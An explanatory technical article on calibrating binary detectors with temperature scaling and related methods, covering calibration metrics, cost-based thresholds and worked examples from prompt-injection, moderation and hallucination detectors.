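# Beta calibration and temperature scaling for binary detectors, and what calibration does to detection thresholds

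## What are a detector's score, its threshold and its calibration?

Temperature scaling and beta calibration turn a binary detector's scores into probabilities. A binary detector is a classifier that answers one yes-or-no question about each input, such as whether an email is phishing. It gives each input a score between 0 and 1 and flags the input if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance, though people often read it that way. A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies. If they don't match, either method can bring them closer after training by passing each score through a small formula whose constants are fitted to labelled examples.

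In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in text that an application's large language model will read, and the model follows them. Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that screens text for such attacks. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested the 86-million-parameter version on 47,611 inputs, of which 41,981 were attacks and 5,630 were harmless. The attacks are the positives, the inputs that actually have the property the detector looks for, and the harmless inputs are the negatives.

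### Scores and logits

Most neural detectors first compute an unbounded number, the logit z, and only then a score s. The sigmoid function takes one to the other:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and in reverse, z = ln(s / (1 − s)).

The fraction s / (1 − s) is the odds, so the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Scores of 0.018, 0.5 and 0.982 correspond to logits of −4, 0 and 4. The choice between score and logit matters most when the score is near 0 or 1. Going from z = 4 to z = 6 raises the score by less than 0.02, to 0.9975, but it raises the odds from about 55:1 to about 403:1.

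A general-purpose language model can also serve as a detector. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) had models choose between answer A (flag this content) and answer B (do not flag it). The score was the probability the model assigned to A, rescaled so that the probabilities of A and B summed to 1, and the logit was ln(P(A)/P(B)). Some commercial detectors return both a verdict and scores. The moderation model in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) outputs yes-or-no flags along with a score for each category of harm.

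### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A detector errs when it flags a negative (a false positive) or fails to flag a positive (a false negative, or miss). The false-positive rate is the share of negatives it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of positives it flags. The miss rate is 100% minus the true-positive rate. Accuracy alone doesn't show which error is more common. Among the models Hu tested as content moderators, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless content and missed 54% of harmful content.

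At the default threshold of 0.5, which is a logit of zero, Prompt Guard 2 missed 39,119 of the 41,981 attacks in the test by Lan and colleagues, so its true-positive rate was 6.8%. It also flagged about 563 harmless inputs, a false-positive rate of 10.0%. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are positive, was therefore 2,862 / (2,862 + 563), or about 84%. This was lower than the base rate, the share of positives among all inputs, which was 88.2%, so an input picked at random was more likely to be an attack than a flagged input was.

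That base rate comes from how the researchers assembled the test set, and ordinary traffic would probably contain far fewer attacks. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, even when both error rates stay fixed. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages. If half of all messages are attacks, its precision is about 99%. If only 100 messages in 100,000 are attacks, it catches 90 of them but also flags 999 harmless messages, so its precision drops to about 8%.

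Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also flags more negatives. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. Flagging at random gives the diagonal. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.757, clearly better than chance, although its point at threshold 0.5 lies below the diagonal. The useful separation must therefore be among scores below 0.5.

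The number 0.5 carries little information by itself. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of detecting AI-generated ideas in long documents, says that a threshold should be reported with its false-positive rate, and sets its own at the score that only 1% of 80,000 human-written documents exceeded. The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes detectors that ranked inputs plausibly but whose performance collapsed at strict thresholds. The paper suggests that poor calibration may be the cause, but does not measure it.

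### What calibration means, and how to measure it

A detector is calibrated if, among the inputs that it scores p, a fraction p are positive, and this holds for every p that it outputs. Writing Y = 1 for a positive input:

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p.

If a calibrated spam filter gives 70% to each of a thousand emails, about 700 of them should be spam. The 70% can't be checked against a single email, which either is spam or isn't. A calibrated detector may still be unable to tell positives from negatives. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) points out that a classifier that gives every input the base rate is perfectly calibrated. On the prompt-injection test set, that classifier would output 0.882 for every input and be useless as a filter.

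Exact scores rarely repeat, so checking calibration on real data usually means grouping nearby scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the observed share of positives on the vertical. A calibrated detector's points lie near the diagonal. Weather forecasters made the same comparison in 1920. *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a table from that year in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts of 40–49%. That is 53%, so the point lies above the diagonal and those forecasts were too low.

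Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average vertical gap between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by how many inputs it holds. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 inputs and five bins:

| Scores in bin | Inputs | Average score | Share positive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| above 0.2, to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
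| above 0.4, to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| above 0.6, to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| above 0.8, to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

ECE = (11 × 0.08 + 7 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.24 + 7 × 0.48 + 2 × 0.05) / 30 ≈ 0.19.

More than half of the total comes from the fourth bin, where the scores average 0.77 but only two of the seven inputs are positive. The result depends on where the bin edges fall. A second widely used version of ECE bins the probability of whichever label the model chose and compares it with accuracy. Hu uses this second version, whose values are not comparable with those in the table. Prompt Guard 2's ECE of 0.821 is of the first kind, and is high because most of the model's scores were close to zero in a test set made up mainly of attacks.

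Two other measures, log loss and the Brier score, need no bins. Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the detector gave to the true label. An attack with a score of 0.9 adds −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed had an average score of 0.0107, and an attack with that score adds −ln 0.0107 = 4.54. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the label (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative), so the same two attacks add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.0107 − 1)² = 0.98. Some authors, including Silva Filho and colleagues, sum the squared differences over both classes, which doubles the figure.

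Both losses are lowest, in expectation, when the detector reports the true probability. If 70% of a group of messages are attacks, reporting 0.7 for all of them gives an expected Brier score of 0.21 and an expected log loss of 0.61, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25 and 0.76. In practice, the two losses differ mainly at extreme scores. A score of exactly 0 on a true attack makes log loss infinite but adds only 1 to the sum of squared errors that the Brier score averages.

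Prompt Guard 2 had a log loss of 5.064 and a Brier score of 0.817 on the test set. Always answering 0.5 would have given 0.693 and 0.25. Neither loss measures calibration alone, because both also fall when a detector gets better at separating positives from negatives. Always answering 0.882 gives an ECE of zero on this test set but still gives a Brier score of about 0.10, entirely because it doesn't separate positives from negatives.

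### Why training leaves scores miscalibrated

Miscalibration is common even though neural networks usually train on log loss, which is lowest on average when scores equal the true probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave what became the standard explanation. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further by pushing their scores closer to 0 and 1. The network makes more mistakes on new inputs, so its scores there are too extreme. Late in the training of one of their image classifiers, log loss on test data rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues noted that they had not established the cause.

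Scores are overconfident when they are too close to 0 or 1, and underconfident when they are too close to the middle. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, report that current image models are underconfident on data resembling their training data. Overconfidence, the older pattern, persists in language models used as moderators. Hu found it in all six general-purpose models. Four dedicated safety classifiers were better calibrated on average, although *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that such classifiers also tend to be overconfident.

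One detector can also err in both directions. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.6 where half the inputs are positive and 0.9 where 99% are. The first score is too high and the second too low, so no general rule like "shrink everything toward the middle" would fix both. The correction a given detector needs has to be found from data.

### Calibrating a detector after training

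Post-hoc calibration does this without retraining. The procedure is the same for nearly every method:

1. Freeze the detector, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on labelled examples that it did not see in training (the calibration set) and record each score with its true label.
3. Pick a type of formula with a few adjustable constants, the calibration map, and search for the constants that give the lowest log loss on those examples.
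4. Pass every new score through the map and use the output as the probability.

Lan and colleagues set aside 2,000 examples for calibrating Prompt Guard 2, and none of them appeared among the 47,611 test inputs.

The detector's training data are unsuitable for step 2. Suppose the detector gives every positive in its training set a logit above zero and every negative a logit below zero. Multiplying all the logits by ever larger numbers then drives the log loss toward zero, so the search in step 3 would make the scores even more extreme than the raw ones and an overconfident detector worse. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a workaround for when labelled data are too scarce to set a portion aside. The method, due to the computer scientist John Platt, splits the data into three parts, trains on two and calibrates on the third, rotates the roles, and averages the three resulting predictions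 for each new input.

The map has few constants because the calibration set is usually much smaller than the training set, and a more flexible formula would fit the noise in the calibration set. Temperature scaling has one constant and beta calibration has three.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression are older methods that remain common points of comparison. Platt scaling multiplies the detector's output by one constant, adds another, and puts the sum through the sigmoid. Platt designed it for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is a signed distance from a decision boundary. With modern detectors, it matters whether the input is the score or the logit. Berta and colleagues treat these as separate methods and consider the logit the more natural input. Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. Among all maps that never decrease as the score rises, it picks the one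 with the lowest squared error on the calibration set, instead of minimising log loss as in step 3. The resulting map is a step function, so inputs with different raw scores can get the same probability.

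## What does perfect calibration guarantee for a binary detector?

If a detector is perfectly calibrated, its operator can compute the best threshold from how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, and can estimate how many flags are false alarms without labelling them. Both results follow directly from the definition of calibration, and they hold even for a detector that can't tell positives from negatives.

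### A threshold computed from costs

Suppose a false positive costs C_FP, a miss costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. If an input has probability p of being positive, flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and leaving it alone is a mistake with probability p:

expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) · C_FP

expected cost of not flagging = p · C_FN

Flagging costs no more than not flagging when (1 − p) · C_FP ≤ p · C_FN. Collecting the terms in p gives the cost-based threshold:

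flag when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001) set out this argument in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If reviewing a harmless message costs $5 of staff time and letting an attack through costs $45, the threshold is 5/(5 + 45) = 0.1. A message with p = 0.2 costs $4 on average if the detector flags it and $9 if it doesn't. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the usual threshold of 0.5 is right only when they are equal.

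If correct decisions also have costs or benefits, the threshold becomes (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP), where C_TN and C_TP are the costs of correctly leaving a negative alone and correctly flagging a positive, and a benefit counts as a negative cost. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 4%.

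Strictly, the p in this derivation is the input's true probability of being positive, which nobody knows. Flach notes in *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration* that the formula is still the best rule in practice if the detector's probabilities are calibrated. Of the inputs that a calibrated detector gives probability p, a fraction p are positive. Flagging them all therefore costs an average of (1 − p) · C_FP per input, and ignoring them all costs p · C_FN. No other rule based only on p has a lower expected cost, though a rule that uses more information might.

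An operator without calibrated probabilities can still search labelled data for the threshold with the lowest total cost. But Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the search has to be repeated whenever the costs change, whereas the same calibration works for any costs. A single searched threshold also wouldn't be enough in the credit-card case, where the costs differ from payment to payment.

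### Counting false alarms without labels

Whether a detector flags an input depends only on p. Among the flagged inputs, then, the share of positives equals the average probability:

precision = P(Y = 1 | flagged) = E[ P(Y = 1 | p) | flagged ] = E[ p | flagged ].

The middle step sorts the flagged inputs into groups with the same p, and the last step uses calibration to replace each group's share of positives with p. Here is a calibrated detector's output for 1,000 messages:

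| Probability p | Messages | Expected attacks | Expected harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 9 | 891 |

At the cost-based threshold of 0.1, the detector flags the 100 messages in the first three rows. Their probabilities add up to 46, so the operator should expect 46 attacks, 54 false alarms and a precision of 46%. The unflagged messages should contain 9 missed attacks. At the costs above, the expected cost is 54 × $5 + 9 × $45 = $675. A threshold of 0.5 would raise precision to 72% but also raise the expected cost to $925, because it would miss 19 attacks.

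*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses these sums to estimate how well a classifier performs on objects whose true class is unknown. The sums are expected values, so the actual counts will vary. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) treats each missing label as positive with probability p, independently of the others in the simplest case, which gives a distribution for precision and similar measures. Under independence, the variance of the number of attacks among the 100 flagged messages is the sum of p(1 − p), which is 17. The expected number of attacks is therefore 46, with a standard deviation of about 4. The spread would be wider if many of the messages came from one attacker and were either all attacks or all harmless.

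A correct precision estimate at one threshold is weak evidence of calibration, because overestimates and underestimates above the threshold can cancel. In the earlier example, the true share of positives was 50% at a score of 0.6 and 99% at a score of 0.9. If the detector flags equal numbers of each, the average score is 0.75 and the precision is 0.745, even though both scores are wrong.

### Why the probability must be that of the positive class

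One version of ECE uses only the probability of the chosen label, called the confidence. For a detector with a threshold of 0.5, the confidence is p for a flagged input and 1 − p for an unflagged one. This ECE measures a weaker property, confidence calibration, which requires that a fraction q of the decisions with confidence q are correct. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), confidence calibration is the most common notion of calibration in recent work.

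A detector with calibrated positive-class probabilities is also confidence-calibrated, but a confidence-calibrated detector may not have calibrated positive-class probabilities. Suppose a detector gives p = 0.95 to 20 messages, of which 5 are attacks, and p = 0.05 to 980 messages, of which 35 are attacks. Every decision has confidence 0.95, and the detector is right about 5 messages in the first group and 945 in the second, or 95% of the total, so its confidence calibration is perfect. But an operator who trusted the 0.95 would expect one false alarm among the 20 flagged messages and would get 15. Confidence calibration misses this error because it pools the two groups, and most of the messages are unflagged. This is a risk for detectors in particular because positives are often rare.

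Silva Filho and colleagues call the two notions equivalent when there are only two classes, but this example contradicts that. They would be equivalent if the check were run separately on flagged and unflagged inputs. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue for separating the predicted classes in this way. In their constructed example, a model makes two diagnoses equally often, each with confidence 0.6. One diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the other is always right. The ECE for confidence is 0, but it rises to 0.4 when the two diagnoses are separated.

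They also found a milder version in a real image classifier, a ResNet-50 with ten classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence and overall accuracy were both about 0.545. But accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Across four networks, separating the classes often doubled or tripled the measured ECE.

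The same problem affects performance estimates. Average confidence can estimate accuracy, but *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that such estimates generalise poorly to imbalanced data, which are common in medical imaging, and proposes fitting separate calibration parameters for each class. For a detection threshold, the calibration of p itself matters, so a low ECE reported in a paper is relevant only if it was computed for p.

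### What calibration leaves open

A base-rate predictor gives every input the base rate, so it is calibrated but useless as a detector. It would output 0.055 for each of the 1,000 messages. That is below the cost-based threshold of 0.1, so it would flag nothing, miss all 55 attacks and cost $2,475, compared with $675 for the detector in the table. Both guarantees still hold. Flagging nothing is the cheapest policy for someone who knows only the base rate, and if the threshold were 0.05, the predictor would flag everything with a precision of 5.5%, which matches its output.

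A detector can be calibrated overall without being calibrated within subgroups. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a language model's answers. Four small models answered 50 questions from each of three benchmarks, giving 600 answers. The hallucination rate was 93% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; 74% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries; and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The overall rate was about 56.5%. A detector that gave every answer a hallucination probability of 0.565 would be calibrated on the full set but badly miscalibrated on each benchmark. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag all 200 ARC-Challenge answers, of which 5 were hallucinations.

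The same problem appeared with real thresholds when Cherif tuned them on one benchmark and applied them to the others. Thresholds tuned on TruthfulQA or Natural Questions gave F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate) between 0.82 and 0.85 on those two benchmarks, but 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. An operator who knows that a detector will serve groups this different can calibrate it separately for each, but needs labelled examples from all of them.

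Calibration is also defined relative to one population of inputs. A phishing detector calibrated on last year's email could give 0.05 to every message in a new campaign, all of them phishing, and still be calibrated on last year's email. The label-free count of false alarms wouldn't reveal the failure, because it is computed from the same probabilities. Even a change in the base rate alone breaks calibration, though this can often be corrected.

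### Calibration error and refinement error

The difference between a badly calibrated detector and an uninformative one shows up in the Brier score and in log loss, both of which split into two parts. Let C be the true share of positives among inputs with score s. For the Brier score,

E[(s − Y)²] = E[(s − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)].

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero if every score equals the true share of positives among inputs with that score. The second is the refinement error, which is zero only if inputs with the same score are all positive or all negative. The split comes from writing s − Y as (s − C) + (C − Y) and squaring it. Among inputs with the same score, s and C are fixed and Y averages C, so the cross term averages zero. The (C − Y)² term averages C(1 − C), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability C.

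Log loss splits the same way. Its calibration error is the average of C ln(C/s) + (1 − C) ln((1 − C)/(1 − s)), and its refinement error is the average of −C ln C − (1 − C) ln(1 − C). *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) gives a short proof for every proper loss, meaning any loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability.

Suppose the four groups in the 1,000 messages had raw scores of 0.99, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.05, while their true shares of attacks were still 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.01. The Brier score would be 0.0307, of which 0.0048 is calibration error and 0.0259 is refinement error. The precision estimated from the raw scores at the threshold of 0.1 would be 64%, when the true figure is 46%. A map that sends 0.99 to 0.90, 0.80 to 0.60, and so on removes the calibration error and corrects the precision estimate. The refinement error stays the same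 because the map changes each group's score but not which messages are in the group or what share of them are attacks.

That holds for any one-to-one map, meaning one that never gives two different scores the same output. A map that merges scores can raise the refinement error. If it gave the last two groups a common probability of 0.02, their combined share of attacks, the output would still be calibrated, but the refinement error would rise to 0.0276. No map of the score can lower the refinement error, because a map can't separate inputs that have the same score. The base-rate predictor gives every input the same probability, so it has the largest possible refinement error, here 0.0520.

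This ceiling gives a rough estimate of how much of Llama Prompt Guard 2's error was calibration error. Always answering the base rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.10, so the model's refinement error can't have been higher than that. Its actual Brier score was 0.817, which means at least 0.71 was calibration error that the right calibration map would remove.

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) use this idea to define calibration error as the largest reduction in loss that any function of the model's output could achieve, and refinement error as the loss that remains. When they tracked both errors while training an image classifier, the two reached their lowest points at different times, and the version with the lowest total loss minimized neither. They recommend choosing the version with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, and then calibrating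 it. The same reasoning applies when choosing between two detectors, because a difference in raw loss may come mostly from calibration error, which is easy to fix.

### A well-calibrated detector that barely ranks

The results in *HalluScan* show how far calibration and ranking can come apart. Cherif tested six methods on the 600 answers. Each gave an answer a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meant to indicate hallucination:

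| Method | What the score is based on | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | the model's ratings of its own claims | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Self-consistency | disagreement among five sampled answers | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment | whether a separate model finds the claims supported by the context | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy | how widely five sampled answers spread over different meanings | 0.527 | 0.083 |
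| Judge | another language model's check of each claim | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval | a check of each claim against retrieved documents | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Semantic entropy had by far the lowest ECE, but its AUROC was close to 0.5, the value for random guessing. With 600 answers, the sampling error in AUROC is about 0.02, so the difference from 0.5 may be noise. Self-evaluation ranked answers best and had an ECE of 0.390.

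The figures for semantic entropy, judge and retrieval come from altered scores. Cherif found that these three methods tended to score correct answers higher than hallucinated ones, and replaced each score s with 1 − s. Semantic entropy's original AUROC was therefore 0.473. For retrieval, the change seems to have made the ranking worse on the pooled data, where an AUROC of 0.454 afterwards implies 0.546 before. Cherif's claim that the reversal has no effect on calibration is wrong. If 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are hallucinations, the score is accurate. After the reversal those answers score 0.1, but 90% of them are still hallucinations. Reversal is a one-to-one map, so it preserves refinement error, but it changes both the ranking and the calibration. The ECE of 0.083 therefore applies only to the reversed score.

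Semantic entropy's low ECE of 0.083 is less impressive than it looks, because a constant output of 0.565, the overall share of positives, would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. A detector's average score can't differ from the share of positives by more than its ECE, so the reversed scores must have averaged within 0.083 of 0.565. Semantic entropy was probably close to a base-rate predictor.

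For decisions that weigh risks, calibrating self-evaluation looks like a better option than using semantic entropy, which Cherif suggests may be more useful there because its probabilities are better calibrated. A strictly increasing map fitted on labelled answers could reduce self-evaluation's calibration error while leaving its AUROC at 0.688, but no such map could raise semantic entropy's AUROC above 0.527.

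## How does temperature scaling turn a logit into a probability?

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a fitted number T, the temperature, and puts the result through the sigmoid:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

A temperature above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves it away from 0.5. Dividing the logit by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. For example, a score of 0.9 has odds of 9:1. With T = 2, the odds become √9 = 3, a probability of 0.75. With T = 0.5, they become 9² = 81, a probability of 0.988.

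| Raw score (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.91 |

Temperature scaling also works for detectors that return only a probability score s, without the logit. With α = 1/T, the rescaled probability is p = s^α / (s^α + (1 − s)^α). *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that using probabilities in place of logits loses nothing. However, if a service rounds 0.9996 to 1, the logit becomes infinite and no temperature will change the score.

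### Fitting the temperature

The best temperature is the one with the lowest log loss on the calibration set. The search is easier in terms of α, as Berta and colleagues explain in the appendix to *CalArena*, because the log loss is convex in α, so it has no false minima. (It isn't convex in T, since it levels off toward ln 2 as T grows.) A positive with logit z adds ln(1 + e^(−αz)) to the total, and a negative adds ln(1 + e^(αz)). Differentiating the average loss gives

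slope = average of z · (p − Y)

curvature = average of z² · p(1 − p).

The curvature is never negative, so the slope never falls as α increases, and the best α is where the slope crosses zero. Berta and colleagues find that point by bisection. They start with one α that is too small and one that is too large, check the sign of the slope at the midpoint, keep the half that contains the crossing, and repeat.

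Suppose a calibration set has 50 messages with a logit of 4, of which 44 are attacks, and 50 with a logit of −4, of which 6 are attacks. The raw scores are 0.982 and 0.018, but the actual shares of attacks are 0.88 and 0.12, so the detector is overconfident. The slope of the mean log loss with respect to α = 1/T is −1.52 at α = 0 and 0.41 at α = 1, so the minimum lies between them. At the midpoint, α = 0.5, the slope is 0.003, so the minimum is just below 0.5. Bisection converges to α = 0.498, or T = 2.01, which changes the two scores to 0.88 and 0.12. Thirty halvings narrow the starting interval by a factor of about a billion, and each takes one pass over the calibration set.

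If every positive in the calibration set scores above 0.5 and every negative scores below it, the fit fails because T goes to zero, just as it would on training data that the detector classifies perfectly. Mattei and Loureiro say the usual cause is a calibration set that is too small, in which case the fit makes an overconfident detector worse. This could easily happen when positives are rare. With a base rate of 1%, a set of 200 messages has a 13% chance of containing no attacks, and the fit then fails if every message scores below 0.5. One remedy is to require T ≥ 1, though this also rules out correcting an underconfident detector. Berta and colleagues instead smooth the fit slightly so that T stays above zero.

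In the opposite failure, T goes to infinity. Mattei and Loureiro state that a single error at the 0.5 threshold guarantees a unique best α, but this α is positive only if the logits of the positives add up to more than those of the negatives. Otherwise the slope of the loss is zero or positive at α = 0, and the best fit outputs 0.5 for every input. A calibration set made up mostly of attacks that the detector scores low would have this effect.

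### What a single temperature can't correct

A score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, and zero divided by any T is still zero, so temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. If only 20% of the inputs that score 0.5 are positive, no value of T can correct their score to 0.2.

The map also treats the two sides of 0.5 alike, because replacing z with −z turns p into 1 − p. A temperature that lowers 0.9 to 0.75 must raise 0.1 to 0.25. This suits a detector whose high scores are too high and whose low scores are too low by the same factor on the logit scale, but not one whose scores are all too high. Nor can any single temperature correct the detector described earlier, which outputs 0.6 where half the inputs are positive and 0.9 where 99% are, because correcting the 0.6 would take an infinite temperature and correcting the 0.9 would take a temperature of 0.48.

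After fitting, the average probability can still differ from the fraction of positives in the calibration set. At the best α, the average of z · (p − Y) is zero, but the average of p − Y may not be. Fitting an intercept as well, a constant added to the log-odds, would make both averages zero, so the probabilities would add up to the number of positives. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so an operator who adds up its probabilities to estimate the number of attacks can be wrong even on the data used for the fit.

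### When temperature scaling is exactly right

Let μ(s) be the true share of positives among inputs with score s. Temperature scaling is exactly right when the log-odds of μ(s) are proportional to the logit. This can happen at any base rate, for example if training has multiplied all the correct log-odds by 2.

Symmetry between the classes gives a reason to expect it. Suppose that swapping the labels "positive" and "negative", and replacing each score s with 1 − s, leaves the problem unchanged. The correct map must then satisfy

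μ(1 − s) = 1 − μ(s).

Suppose also that the correct map belongs to the beta calibration family, with log-odds a·ln s − b·ln(1 − s) + c. Replacing s with 1 − s has to reverse the sign of the log-odds, so

a·ln(1 − s) − b·ln s + c = −a·ln s + b·ln(1 − s) − c,

which simplifies to

(a − b) · (ln s + ln(1 − s)) + 2c = 0.

This has to hold for every s, and ln s + ln(1 − s) changes with s, so a = b and c = 0. The log-odds are then a·z, which is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Symmetry alone does not imply temperature scaling, because a map with log-odds z³ is also symmetric.

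*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the logits z of positives and of negatives each follow a normal distribution, the correct log-odds are generally a quadratic in z with an intercept. The z² term disappears if the two distributions have the same variance v. If their means are also m and −m and the base rate is 50%, the intercept disappears too, and the correct log-odds are 2mz/v. With m = 4 and v = 16, this is z/2, so the right temperature is 2, and an input with a logit of 4 has an 88% chance of being positive. If the base rate were 1% with the same two distributions, the correct log-odds would have an intercept of −4.6, and the same input would have a 7% chance.

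### Two cases where one temperature was nearly enough

Comparisons between two texts can be made symmetric by design. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, Fathullah and Gales (2025) had Flan-T5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, judge which of two summaries was better. The score was the probability of answer A relative to answer B. Because the score depended on the order of the summaries, in one version they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Swapping the summaries then turns a score of p into exactly 1 − p and reverses the correct answer, so the symmetry condition holds if the data include every pair in both orders.

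They then fitted one temperature for each of four qualities on which people had rated the summaries. The ECE, in percent, was:

| Quality | One order, raw | One order, scaled | Both orders, raw | Both orders, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherency | 9.80 | 1.02 | 2.83 | 2.58 |
| Consistency | 3.77 | 0.68 | 1.82 | 1.72 |
| Fluency | 9.87 | 1.28 | 4.84 | 1.08 |
| Relevancy | 11.86 | 0.98 | 6.20 | 1.07 |

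Fathullah and Gales conclude that temperature scaling almost entirely removes the miscalibration. They chose each temperature to minimise ECE on the same comparisons they used for evaluation, but this probably makes the results look only slightly better than they would on new data, because they fitted only one constant to up to 24,000 comparisons per quality.

Temperature scaling improved the symmetric version less. Averaging the two orders had already removed much of the error, and for coherency and consistency the temperature then had almost no effect. Symmetry guarantees that no intercept is needed, but the correct map can still be curved. The single-order figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they use the confidence version of ECE, which pools choices of A with choices of B, so opposite errors in the two can cancel out. Pooling isn't a problem when both orders are averaged,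 because symmetry makes the two kinds of choice equally well calibrated.

Temperature scaling also worked well for Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, without any built-in symmetry. They trained a 210-million-parameter classifier on about a million examples to decide whether a language model's answer to a question matches a reference answer. The raw probabilities were already reasonably calibrated, and a temperature of 1.75 brought the reliability diagram almost onto the diagonal. That temperature lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.93 and one of 0.9 to 0.78.

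### Why it became the default method

Temperature scaling became popular through its use on image classifiers with many classes. These classifiers compute one logit per class and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same T. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, which gives the binary formula above.

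In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible methods, including matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with a fitted weighted sum of all the logits. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling raised it to 25.5% because it overfitted its 10,100 constants to the 5,000 calibration images. Vector scaling, a version with a separate multiplier for each class, ended up with nearly equal multipliers, so a single multiplier was enough.

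Temperature scaling was also attractive because it never changes the predicted class, since the largest logit is still the largest after division by T. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other method that is linear in the logits has this property for every possible input. In the binary case, if the calibrated log-odds are αz + c and c is not zero, the decision at 0.5 flips for any logit z between 0 and −c/α.

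Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. He checked whether the best α differed from 1.

### Why these advantages matter less when positives are rare

A binary detector gains little from temperature scaling having fewer constants to fit. With two classes, matrix scaling reduces to Platt scaling on logits, which has only two constants, and beta calibration has only three. Guo and colleagues' comparison included one clearly binary task, labelling movie reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Temperature scaling and matrix scaling both reduced ECE on that task from 6.63% to 1.84%, using 872 calibration reviews.

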